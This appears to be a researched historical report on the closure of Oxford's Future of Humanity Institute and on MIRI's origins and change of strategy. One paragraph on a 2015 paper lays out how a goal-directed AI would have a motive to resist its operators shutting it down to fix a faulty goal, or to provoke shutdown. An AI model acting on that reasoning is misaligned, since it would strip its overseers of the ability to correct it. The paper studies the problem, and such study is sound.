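# The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute and the change of strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

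## What were the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the threats that could ruin them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an independent charity in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it became known for mathematical research on how to make AI systems safe once they are more intelligent than people. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now prioritize policy and public communication over research.

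Both institutes worked on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an asteroid large enough to kill everyone and a permanent worldwide tyranny, which people would survive but could never replace with anything better. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans). The two often corresponded, as the journalist Tom Ough reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter of his book on people who try to prevent catastrophes.

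### A three-year project at Oxford

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty). Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, told him that the IT entrepreneur James Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, he won Martin over at a dinner for donors. Ough also tells this story in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier magazine version of the chapter, but in the book Bostrom says that there was no single turning point and that he no longer remembers which dinner happened when. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part paid for a few people at FHI for three years.

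The money came through the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, which backed a range of institutes that crossed Oxford's faculty boundaries. The Future of Humanity Institute's first web page described it as part of the School, and *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'*, a later University of Oxford news item, credits the School with setting it up. The staff, however, worked in the Faculty, where Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and one of the first hires, had his job interview in front of Faculty staff. The School paid for FHI and promoted it, but the Faculty housed it and was still there when the School's funding ran out.

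FHI's first web page expressed the hope that the institute would become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It listed four programmes: global catastrophic risks, the use of technology to raise human potential, the ethics of human enhancement, and the effects of future technologies. It mentioned artificial intelligence once, alongside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology.

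Much of what outsiders know about the following years comes from the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg warns that his insider's account is biased and incomplete. He describes a small and rather poor institute, with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom for the first few years. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, examined the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The staff delivered what the grant required and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about more. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. That is a lot for four people, so the count presumably includes work by associates. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this output may have done more to satisfy the grants than to advance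 the institute's mission.

Bostrom's researchers had modest offices and insecure jobs, but he gave them unusual freedom. They did not have to teach, and over time they faced less pressure to publish in the usual academic journals. Bostrom told Ough that he thought of the researchers as jewels and the institute as a setting that should let them shine with as few distractions as possible.

The insecurity was partly deliberate. FHI hired people on fixed-term contracts, usually for two or three years. Sandberg explains that universities rarely dismiss anyone, so a short contract was FHI's only way to part with a researcher who turned out to be a poor fit. This let Bostrom take chances on people with odd backgrounds. By Sandberg's rough estimate, FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired.

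Sandberg divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 as follows: 60% from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin (a reinsurer insures other insurance companies) and 20% from private donors. The sums behind these shares are small:

- The School gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 through a programme on future technology.
- Amlin gave £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016.
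- Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016, and a private donor supplemented the technology programme with £225,000.

That adds up to £4.4 million at most, or roughly £400,000 a year. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the year the School's direct funding ended, probably because the later money went to the technology programme and reached FHI only indirectly.

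The percentages also cannot cover all of FHI's funding, because the sums leave no room for several research grants that Sandberg mentions elsewhere. These include European Union funding for the enhancement project, $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute (a charity that funds work on existential risk), and €2 million from the European Research Council for a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty. The 60/20/20 split seems to describe FHI's core funding. By 2015 the institute probably depended less on the School than the split suggests.

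Relying on such sources could mean working on a funder's problem. Insurance companies use the same few imperfect models of natural catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether a shared error in them could bring down many insurers at once. FHI worked on the problem for several years and in 2015 produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit for the institute.

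Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) changed FHI's position. It grew out of the AI chapter of a more general book on existential risk that he began writing in 2009. *Superintelligence* dealt with the danger that people might build a machine far more intelligent than themselves and fail to control it, and it became a bestseller. FHI had by then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Its funding rose substantially after the book, mainly through grants in 2017 and 2018 from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.

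With more money, the institute added teams. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, on the reasoning that a technical solution to AI safety would be of little use if nobody applied it. In 2018 FHI opened a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to learn and explore, and began to fund doctoral students at Oxford. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, in an office so full that some people had to stand during research meetings.

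### A charity for "friendly AI"

MIRI began outside any university, and its original aim was the opposite of its later one. Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school to teach himself. He and the Atkinses founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalls that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

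Yudkowsky then looked into how to give a machine good goals and concluded that the assumption was wrong, because skill at reaching a goal doesn't make the goal good. Bostrom's well-known illustration is an AI told to improve the output of a paperclip factory. If it can also improve itself, it may turn the Earth, and then parts of space, into facilities for making paperclips, without any malice towards the people in the way. Around 2003 the institute shifted its work to the problem of giving machines good goals.

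Yudkowsky called the solution "Friendly AI". In an early notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he explained the phrase as "goal architectures for benevolence", meaning ways of designing an AI's goals so that it acts for people's good. The institute intended to build such an AI itself. According to Timelines Wiki, its tax returns from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". If the earliest returns already had that wording, the word "friendly" came before the shift in 2003, and that shift was mostly in Yudkowsky's view of how hard the problem was.

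From about 2006 to 2012, the institute focused less on research than on finding people who might one day do it. It co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI. In its own history, MIRI traces LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality, to those posts, while Sandberg traces it to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI helped to start in November 2006. The two institutes were close in these years, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008.

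In 2013 the institute took its present name and concentrated on alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its own branch of the subject was agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, reasoning and decisions are in an idealised agent. MIRI's researchers asked what they could prove about any system that pursues a goal competently, whatever it was built from, rather than testing existing programs.

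A problem from a 2015 paper by Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, Armstrong of FHI and another co-author illustrates the style. Suppose that an AI has a faulty goal and its operators want to switch it off to repair it. The AI cannot reach its goal once it is off, so if it reasons well it has a motive to stop them. The operators could make shutdown worth something to the AI as well, but if it is worth too much, the AI has a motive to provoke it, and if it is worth too little, the AI still has a motive to prevent it. The difficulty comes from the structure of the goal and does not go away when the AI becomes more capable.

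MIRI ran workshops on problems of this kind and paid for groups elsewhere to run their own. In 2017 it added a second line of research that involved much more engineering.

Donors paid for all of this. In his early notice, Yudkowsky announced that the institute had become a 501(c)(3) public charity, the American tax status that lets donors deduct their gifts, and invited contributions by cheque, credit card or PayPal. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists 4,488 distinct donors since 2000, but a few of them gave far more than the rest. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given almost $15 million, according to the article on MIRI at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $900,000.

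### Who employed, who held the money and who could close

Unlike MIRI, FHI had a host institution, a larger body that legally employed its staff and held its funds. Most of the practical differences between the two follow from this.

| | FHI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Research group inside Oxford University | Nonprofit corporation |
| Employer of the staff | Oxford University, through the Faculty | MIRI |
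| Holder of the money | The Faculty, in an account for FHI | MIRI |
| Who can close it | Oxford University | MIRI's board of directors |

As director, Bostrom led FHI's research and shaped its team, but he did not employ its members. A gift to FHI also did not go to a separate organisation of that name. Sandberg describes a grant that FHI could not spend, even after the funder and the university had approved it, until the money reached FHI's account within the Faculty.

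The sources agree that the power to close the Future of Humanity Institute lay in Oxford, but differ on who held it. In its closing statement, the institute wrote that the Faculty decided not to renew the last contracts. The university told Ough only that the closure followed a review of its research structures, as part of its "governance processes", and did not name the body that decided. Fixed-term contracts, which had let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, also gave Oxford a simple way to close the institute. A fixed-term post ends if the employer does nothing, whereas ending a permanent post requires dismissing somebody.

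Being part of a university also had advantages. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom called Oxford a "big creaky wheel" whose inefficiency leaves hiding places where strange projects can grow and people with unusual interests are safe from ridicule. The Oxford name helped even people outside the university. Yudkowsky had no academic standing of his own, and Ough believes that Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia when he later co-wrote research with Bostrom.

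MIRI is an independent organization. Its *Form 990* (2025), the annual return of an American charity, shows a corporation that dates from 2000 and has its own chief financial officer. In MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, the auditors address their report to MIRI's board of directors. MIRI can create posts and use grants without a faculty's approval, but no larger body has to cover its salaries if donations run out.

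The key figure for an organisation in that position is its runway, the time it can operate on its reserves, which is calculated by dividing those reserves by yearly spending. A charity with $12 million in reserves that spends $6 million a year has a runway of two years, or one year if it doubles its spending and raises no new money. Runway would have been a poor guide to FHI's future, because FHI's reserves could pay researchers only for as long as Oxford was willing to employ them.

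## How did Oxford come to close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Oxford wound FHI down for more than three years before closing it. In 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, so the institute shrank as people left. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI still had money, because a large part of its biggest grant was unspent.

Almost all the evidence comes from FHI's side. Sandberg wrote the final report as a member of the institute, and FHI's closing statement covers the years from 2020 to 2024 in three sentences. Ough's chapter on FHI in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) draws mainly on interviews with former staff. He approached Oxford, but the chair of the Faculty declined to comment, and the university answered his detailed questions with the short statement it had already given to the press. Ough is often the only source for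 the period between the freeze and the decision of late 2023.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives FHI £1.6 million | Sandberg |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy awards a further £13.3 million | Sandberg |
| 2020 | The Faculty freezes hiring and fundraising | Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg; Ough (late 2020) |
| 2021 | FHI moves to Trajan House | Sandberg |
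| June 2022 | Headcount is back at its 2017 level | Ough |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes his 1996 email with an apology; Oxford later suspends him | Ough |
| August 2023 | Oxford clears Bostrom, who returns to work | Ough |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts | Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes | Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg, Ough |

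### The grants of 2017 and 2018

In early 2017, FHI was receiving and spending about £1 million a year. Most of its income came from academic grants, which arrived in large, unpredictable lumps. It had about £327,000 in reserves that it could use for any purpose, enough for about four months of spending.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,620,452 to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves and use the rest for new junior staff. With more than a year's spending in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded, and could promise to keep researchers on between grants. FHI likewise said in its own announcement that it would depend less on large academic grants and could hire more flexibly.

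Open Philanthropy had some doubts about how much good extra money would do. It thought much of FHI's most important work came from Bostrom himself, whose research already had funding, and that he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance. If so, doubling the budget would produce much less than twice the value. Open Philanthropy added that Bostrom's choice to divide his attention this way wasn't necessarily unreasonable.

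The award of July 2018 was far larger. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, slightly more than Sandberg's figure of £13.3 million. Spread evenly, that is about £4.5 million a year, more than four times what FHI was spending in 2017. The award covered AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's name for research into which considerations matter most for humanity's future. Sandberg writes that the donation behind it was then the largest in the Faculty's history.

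FHI could use most of this money only if it could employ people. The largest parts were for the Research Scholars Programme and for recruiting and keeping researchers in biosecurity and AI governance. Open Philanthropy also made part of the award conditional on successful hiring. By its last listed update, in January 2021, it had committed $12,250,810, roughly £9 million to £10 million at the exchange rates of those years. So roughly a quarter to a third of the maximum still depended on FHI filling posts.

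Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant remained unspent because the Faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and then imposed hiring freezes. The unspent part may include both money Oxford already held and the conditional funds that Open Philanthropy had not yet committed.

Open Philanthropy kept funding FHI. It lists eight grants to the institute, totaling about $20.4 million, and it awarded about 70% of that in 2017 and 2018.

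### The freeze of 2020

One FHI veteran told Ough about a session in 2019 in which some of the staff listed existential risks to the institute itself in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some version of trouble with the administration, and some suggested a hiring freeze. Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were already slowing FHI down.

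According to FHI's closing statement and Sandberg's report, the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Ough places the freeze in late 2020 and attributes it to the university. Both attributions could be right, since the Faculty is part of the university, but neither shows how high up the decision was made. FHI could not take on new staff or research scholars, except during a brief thaw that it negotiated.

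Every former staff member whom Ough interviewed about the freeze believed that it and several related measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. Oxford has not explained its reasons. Sandberg's remark about limited capacity suggests a more mundane one, that the Faculty couldn't process appointments as fast as FHI's new money allowed. Both explanations could be true, because an overworked administration can come to resent the group that causes the work.

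The freeze on fundraising didn't stop all new grants either. Open Philanthropy recommended $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, to go through the University of Oxford. The grant's title dates it to 2021, after the freeze had begun. Perhaps the Faculty made an exception for a funder that already supported these programmes. In any case, it was odd for FHI to win new money for young researchers when it could rarely appoint any.

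### How an institute with money can shrink

In an organisation with permanent staff, a hiring freeze mostly prevents growth, and the workforce shrinks slowly as people retire or find other jobs. FHI's staff were on fixed-term contracts, so it had to keep hiring just to stay the same size.

Suppose, for a rough estimate, that FHI had 40 people on contracts averaging two and a half years. About 16 contracts would then end each year. If FHI extended 30% of them, which is Sandberg's estimate for its whole history, about 11 people would leave each year. Without replacements, the institute would shrink to about 23 people in eighteen months. If the freeze also blocked extensions, everyone on a contract of three years or less would be gone by late 2023, three years after the freeze began.

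The real decline was less regular than this. Some people left before their contracts ended, a whole team departed at once, and a few new people joined when the freeze eased. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal post from the week of the closure, Sandberg confirms that the contracts made the freeze worse. He writes that they had attracted people who cared more about the work than about their careers, but "really bit us once we could not hire".

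FHI couldn't use its money to get around the freeze, because a gift had to go through Oxford several times before it could be used to pay anyone's salary.

1. The university had to accept the gift. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for medium-range forecasts for the whole world, but Ough reports that accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers. The expansion never happened.
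2. The money then had to reach FHI's account within the Faculty. For the small grant that Sandberg describes, this step alone took 308 emails. FHI's administrators turned the number into a joke unit of work, "the Oxford".
3. Finally, Oxford had to appoint the person. Appointments had to fit the university's pay structure. Sandberg adds that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy.

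Blocking the last step made the earlier ones pointless. It also reduced FHI's potential income, because part of the 2018 award depended on hiring.

Open Philanthropy lists one grant, $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses, that was paid through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. The grant may have eased FHI's administrative burden, but the charity could not appoint anyone to a post at Oxford.

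### From forty staff back to the size of 2017

FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to argue to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that the institute should have more autonomy. Ough gives no date for this but places it before August 2021. Staff told him that Oxford did not receive the request well, and FHI remained under the Faculty. Open Philanthropy was probably the best advocate FHI could have found, because it had given the Faculty the largest donation it had ever received. If Open Philanthropy couldn't get the institute more independence, FHI had little chance of doing so alone.

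FHI's AI governance team, its largest, left the university in 2021. That August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom estimates that this set FHI back administratively by about a year.

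The institute also moved from Littlegate House in central Oxford, where it had always been based, to Trajan House on the outskirts of the city. In its early years it had shared Littlegate House with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which Sandberg describes as a natural ally. Its new neighbours were the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits, whose staff did not work for the university. Unlike them, FHI's researchers could not use the building's nap room, because they were university employees.

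The move made intellectual sense because these neighbours worked on many of the same problems. Ough suspects that it did little to improve FHI's relations with the university. It also failed to recreate the old atmosphere. Boxes stood unopened in the new rooms for months, and senior staff came in less often.

Tanya Singh left in June 2022 after five years in senior operations jobs. FHI had grown to about 40 people while she was there, but Ough reports that by the time she left, its headcount had fallen back to what it was when she arrived in 2017. He doesn't give the number.

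FHI had coped with Oxford's procedures partly because its administrators worked extreme hours, in Singh's case up to 22 hours a day. After she left, the Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator on secondment, who worked a fraction of her hours. FHI now had fewer researchers to support, but it had also lost much of its capacity to deal with the university.

For a few months that summer, the institute's prospects seemed to improve. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to give huge sums to longtermist projects, which aim to improve the very long-run future. Many people, including FHI staff, travelled between Trajan House and the Bahamas, where he was based. But FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, although both of Ough's accounts date its collapse to October. Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers, and the scandal damaged the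 reputation of the effective altruism movement and of FHI with it.

FHI's financial loss is hard to estimate. A new donor could not have lifted the freeze, and FHI already had more money than Oxford would let it spend. The collapse probably did more to limit FHI's option of leaving Oxford, since an independent institute would have needed new funding.

### The email of 1996 and the suspension

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email" on Twitter. The document reproduced a message that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, in a discussion about offensive ways of speaking. He had written that black people are more stupid than white people, as an example of a blunt sentence that he liked and thought true. He had used a racial slur to describe how most listeners would understand the sentence. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist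 who had become a critic of the movement, had found the email. Bostrom expected Torres to publish it and decided to publish it first.

Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it completely. He says he had already apologised within 24 hours of sending it in 1996. In his new apology he wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care is deeply unfair and sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity. He added that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology together as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one alumnus called it insensitive.

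The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. According to Ough, Bostrom's staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, but the university refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director. Bostrom was the director, so nobody could negotiate on FHI's behalf while he was suspended.

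Ough reports that in August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. Bostrom returned to his duties. Ough quotes the words addressed to Bostrom, and Ough's two accounts are this report's only sources for the finding.

### The plans to save the institute

The senior staff spent these years looking for a way to keep FHI alive. Ough describes four ideas, none of which succeeded.

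One option was to divide Bostrom's job, with Bostrom continuing to direct the research and a chief executive taking over the management. This might have improved relations with the Faculty, since Cotton-Barratt had complained in his letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of those relations. But the Faculty would still have controlled FHI's appointments and accounts.

The staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges. The colleges are self-governing, with their own money and employees, so FHI could have kept the Oxford name under a different employer.

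Efforts to move FHI to another department got as far as discussions with the Faculty of Physics. Ough reports that FHI's staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the plan, but gives no evidence that it did. Physics may also have had its own reasons to hesitate, since FHI was known to be hard to administer and did little physics.

The last idea was to spin FHI out of Oxford as a separate organisation, which could then have hired whomever it wanted at whatever salary it could afford. Ough writes that the staff were reluctant because they valued their association with the university. Money was presumably an obstacle too, because the Faculty held FHI's funds and a spin-out would have needed either an agreement to transfer them or new grants. FHI would have been in a stronger position to leave in 2019, when it had about 40 staff and a large new grant, and not leaving then may be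 part of what Bostrom regrets.

### The last contracts and Oxford's explanation

In late 2023, within months of Bostrom's return, the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. The closing statement and Sandberg's report agree on this, but neither gives an exact date. At least one researcher learned only in March 2024 that the institute itself was closing. Bostrom told Ough that the end was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out".

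FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In the Oxford Times, a local newspaper, a university spokesperson attributed the closure to the same review of research structures that the university mentioned to Ough. The spokesperson also acknowledged FHI's important contribution to an emerging field and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. In that statement, the spokesperson did not mention the freeze, the unspent money or any fault in FHI's research or conduct.

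Bostrom says that Oxford gave him a more specific reason: it lacked the "operational bandwidth", or administrative capacity, to manage FHI. He also asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and says the university told him it had not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this account, but that is weak confirmation, since Oxford hasn't answered any of Ough's other questions in detail either.

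The lack of capacity is a believable reason for the freeze in 2020, but a less convincing one for the closure. By 2020 FHI had grown quickly and had money for many more posts, and Sandberg himself writes that the Faculty had limited capacity for hiring. But by June 2022 FHI was no larger than in 2017, and it should have needed fewer appointments and less paperwork than at its peak. The freeze had also made it harder for FHI to replace the administrators who had done much of that work. If Oxford was short of capacity in late 2023, its own policy had probably contributed to the shortage.

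The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before Bostrom published the email, or the fall in headcount by June 2022. It could still have influenced the final decision. The Faculty let the last contracts expire shortly after an investigation that had kept Bostrom from his post as director. A university already tired of the institute might have been less willing to defend it after a public scandal. The only direct evidence against this is Bostrom's report that Oxford denied it, and he has an obvious interest in people believing the denial.

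## Why did the institute and its faculty fall out?

FHI's former staff disagree about why relations with the Faculty broke down. Some accuse the Faculty of obstruction, while others blame Bostrom's management. A less personal explanation is that a philosophy department and an institute for unconventional research valued different things. Bostrom's 1996 email and FHI's ties to Sam Bankman-Fried may also have embarrassed Oxford.

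A combination of these explanations fits the dates best. FHI had neglected its host for years, and the large grants of 2017 and 2018 probably turned a manageable irritation into a serious burden for the Faculty. The scandals came too late to start the conflict, but they may have ended whatever support FHI had left. Ough reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who stayed until the end, gave a speech at the staff's pub gathering to mark the closure and called the institute's death "over-determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

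### The witnesses

Nearly all the testimony comes from people who worked for FHI. That includes Sandberg's final report, a history of the institute that Oxford's research archive holds under the Philosophy Faculty's name, with a deposit date four days before the closure. The closest thing to a view from inside the Faculty is a remark to Ough by an anonymous academic with links to it. The remark does little to defend the Faculty, since it compares FHI to a special forces team killed by paperwork.

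FHI's own people don't agree with each other, though.

| Witness | Role at FHI | Time there | What they mainly fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Director | 2005–2024 | The Faculty's rules and procedures |
| Anders Sandberg | Researcher | 2006–2024 | The Faculty's bureaucracy, but also FHI's neglect of university politics |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator | 2011–2015 | Bostrom's handling of the Faculty |
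| Niel Bowerman | Assistant director | 2015–2017 | Different ideas of what research is worth |
| Jan Kulveit | Researcher | 2018–2023 | The slowness of academic grants |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Head of the Research Scholars Programme | Until August 2021 | Bostrom's management |

These people's admissions that FHI was at fault deserve more weight than their complaints about the Faculty, because they cared about the institute and had little reason to invent its failings. They may still have had grievances of their own. Cotton-Barratt criticised Bostrom in a resignation letter. Ó hÉigeartaigh went on to help run a similar institute at Cambridge, where he had less freedom than Bostrom, and he admits to some frustration at how Bostrom used his better position. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Bowerman know how the friction developed, but they left years before the freeze and did not see what happened in 2020.

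### The case against the Faculty

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Sandberg more bluntly describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His best evidence is the small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account. If each email took five minutes to read or write, that is almost 26 hours of work. The university had already approved the grant, so the delay probably arose in the Faculty.

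Sandberg doesn't date this episode, explain what the emails were about, or compare it with the experience of other groups in the Faculty. Perhaps every group's grants took hundreds of emails, in which case the Faculty was slow but did not single out FHI. An alumnus told Ough that FHI once lost a new hire because the Faculty took too long.

The Covid forecasting project had higher stakes. During the first wave, FHI researchers gave several governments tailored analysis, and their forecasts reached 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg. Kulveit hoped that the expansion would warn countries about a possible second wave, but the university found the funding too difficult to accept.

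This shows that Oxford's procedures could block useful work even when someone else was willing to pay for it. It is weaker evidence of hostility, because Ough attributes the problem to the university, not specifically to the Faculty. Kulveit himself blames the fact that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis. He worried that the same would happen with other risks FHI studied.

Sandberg writes that FHI's AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape restrictions that the Faculty's administration had imposed. The team's willingness to give up a position at Oxford makes its complaint more credible. But the freeze was already in force by then, so we can infer little from the team's departure about why the Faculty had introduced it.

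Several former staff members told Ough that relations worsened when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment, and Ough does not attribute any particular decision to him. The timing is hard to interpret because FHI's largest grant and its programmes for young researchers also date from 2018, so the Faculty's workload would have grown under any chair.

FHI then kept growing until just before the pandemic. The Faculty must have processed many appointments during Timpson's first two years, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to restrict FHI from 2018 onwards. It seems more likely that relations deteriorated as the requests accumulated. Bostrom complains most about 2019 and 2020, when he says new rules and limits threw "sand into the gears". By then FHI was at its largest, and the new controls could have been meant to drive it out or to manage a group that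 had grown quickly.

FHI and the Faculty also had serious friction long before Timpson. When Ó hÉigeartaigh joined in 2011, FHI staff already saw the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do.

### The case against Bostrom's management

Ó hÉigeartaigh met the administrator, who was supposedly a tyrant, and arranged to see him once a month. He learned that FHI could do almost everything it wanted, as long as it followed the right procedure or told the right person in advance. FHI had often done neither, which had created a lot of extra work for the administrator. Once the meetings began, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. On one Easter Monday, he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

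If Ó hÉigeartaigh remembers correctly, the Faculty's obstruction in 2011 was partly a reaction to FHI's own behaviour, and FHI could fix the problem with one meeting a month. However, he is describing his own success. He also doubts that the same approach would have worked later, when both sides were more entrenched.

After the closure, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", as quoted by Ough. He accepts that Bostrom had to defend FHI's intellectual independence, and that this sometimes annoyed the university. But he objects that Bostrom was just as stubborn about things that had no bearing on the research, including fonts and expensive cups. He thinks an institute with strange ideas should be easy to deal with in other respects, because it will need goodwill when something important is at stake.

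The university's complaints were mostly small. Ough mentions staff who used Gmail instead of Outlook or travelled without a risk assessment. FHI also once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the Faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. Still, the Faculty was responsible for FHI's staff and accounts, so it had a legitimate interest in where staff travelled and what they spent.

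Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter is the best evidence against Bostrom's management because he wrote it in August 2021, well before the closure, and addressed it to Bostrom. Ough has read the letter and describes its tone as gentle. In it, Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with his staff and neglected the relationship with the university in favour of his own research. Cotton-Barratt says he hoped the letter would help FHI improve.

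The freeze was already in place before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. But the letter describes habits that were probably much older, and Bostrom believes it did administrative damage once it reached the Faculty. He called it well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and blamed effective altruism's culture of extreme openness.

Bostrom's working routine makes the criticism plausible. He arrived at the office in the afternoon, worked into the small hours and spent six months of each year with his wife and son. Tanya Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. Bostrom protected himself from distractions, as he wanted to protect his researchers, but he was the person the Faculty most needed to speak to.

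Sandberg concedes much of this in a section of his report called "Where we failed". He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He also thinks FHI kept its informal structure for too long as it grew, and delegated poorly. These admissions are strong evidence that the institute contributed to its own problems, because Sandberg wrote as a loyal member of FHI and is otherwise very critical of the Faculty.

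In early 2023, while Oxford was investigating the email, a harsher critic posted anonymously online, urging Bostrom to resign as director and continue as a researcher. The critic claimed that Bostrom had gone through five to ten administrators in a decade because he micromanaged them, and that he had discouraged FHI from investing in its relationship with the university.

The post also says the Faculty would not let FHI hire until the institute had resolved its administrative problems, a reason for the freeze that neither Sandberg nor Ough reports. If that is right, the Faculty may at first have meant the freeze to make FHI reform, not to close it. The post cites no letters or minutes from 2020, which could show whether the Faculty set such a condition.

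This evidence deserves less weight than Cotton-Barratt's letter. The writer wanted to avoid "interpersonal drama" and didn't say whether they had ever worked at FHI. The letter had been circulating among staff and allies for more than a year before the post appeared, so the writer may have borrowed from it. Former colleagues who replied to the post were divided. One, who had worked at FHI for two years, broadly agreed with it. Another, a research scholar there from 2018 to 2020, said they had never heard anyone at FHI suggest that Bostrom should step down, although everyone knew it had severe logistical problems.

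### The defence of Bostrom

Some of Bostrom's critics also defend him. Ó hÉigeartaigh believes that nobody else could have created FHI. Universities constantly push researchers towards conventional projects that will please committees, and he thinks it took someone as stubborn as Bostrom to resist. Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI" and that the world had lost something special.

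Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who has turned against FHI's approach, told Ough that Bostrom's leadership was autocratic and that he disregarded the signs of trouble. She too thinks stubbornness is a good quality in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute that has to survive in a political environment.

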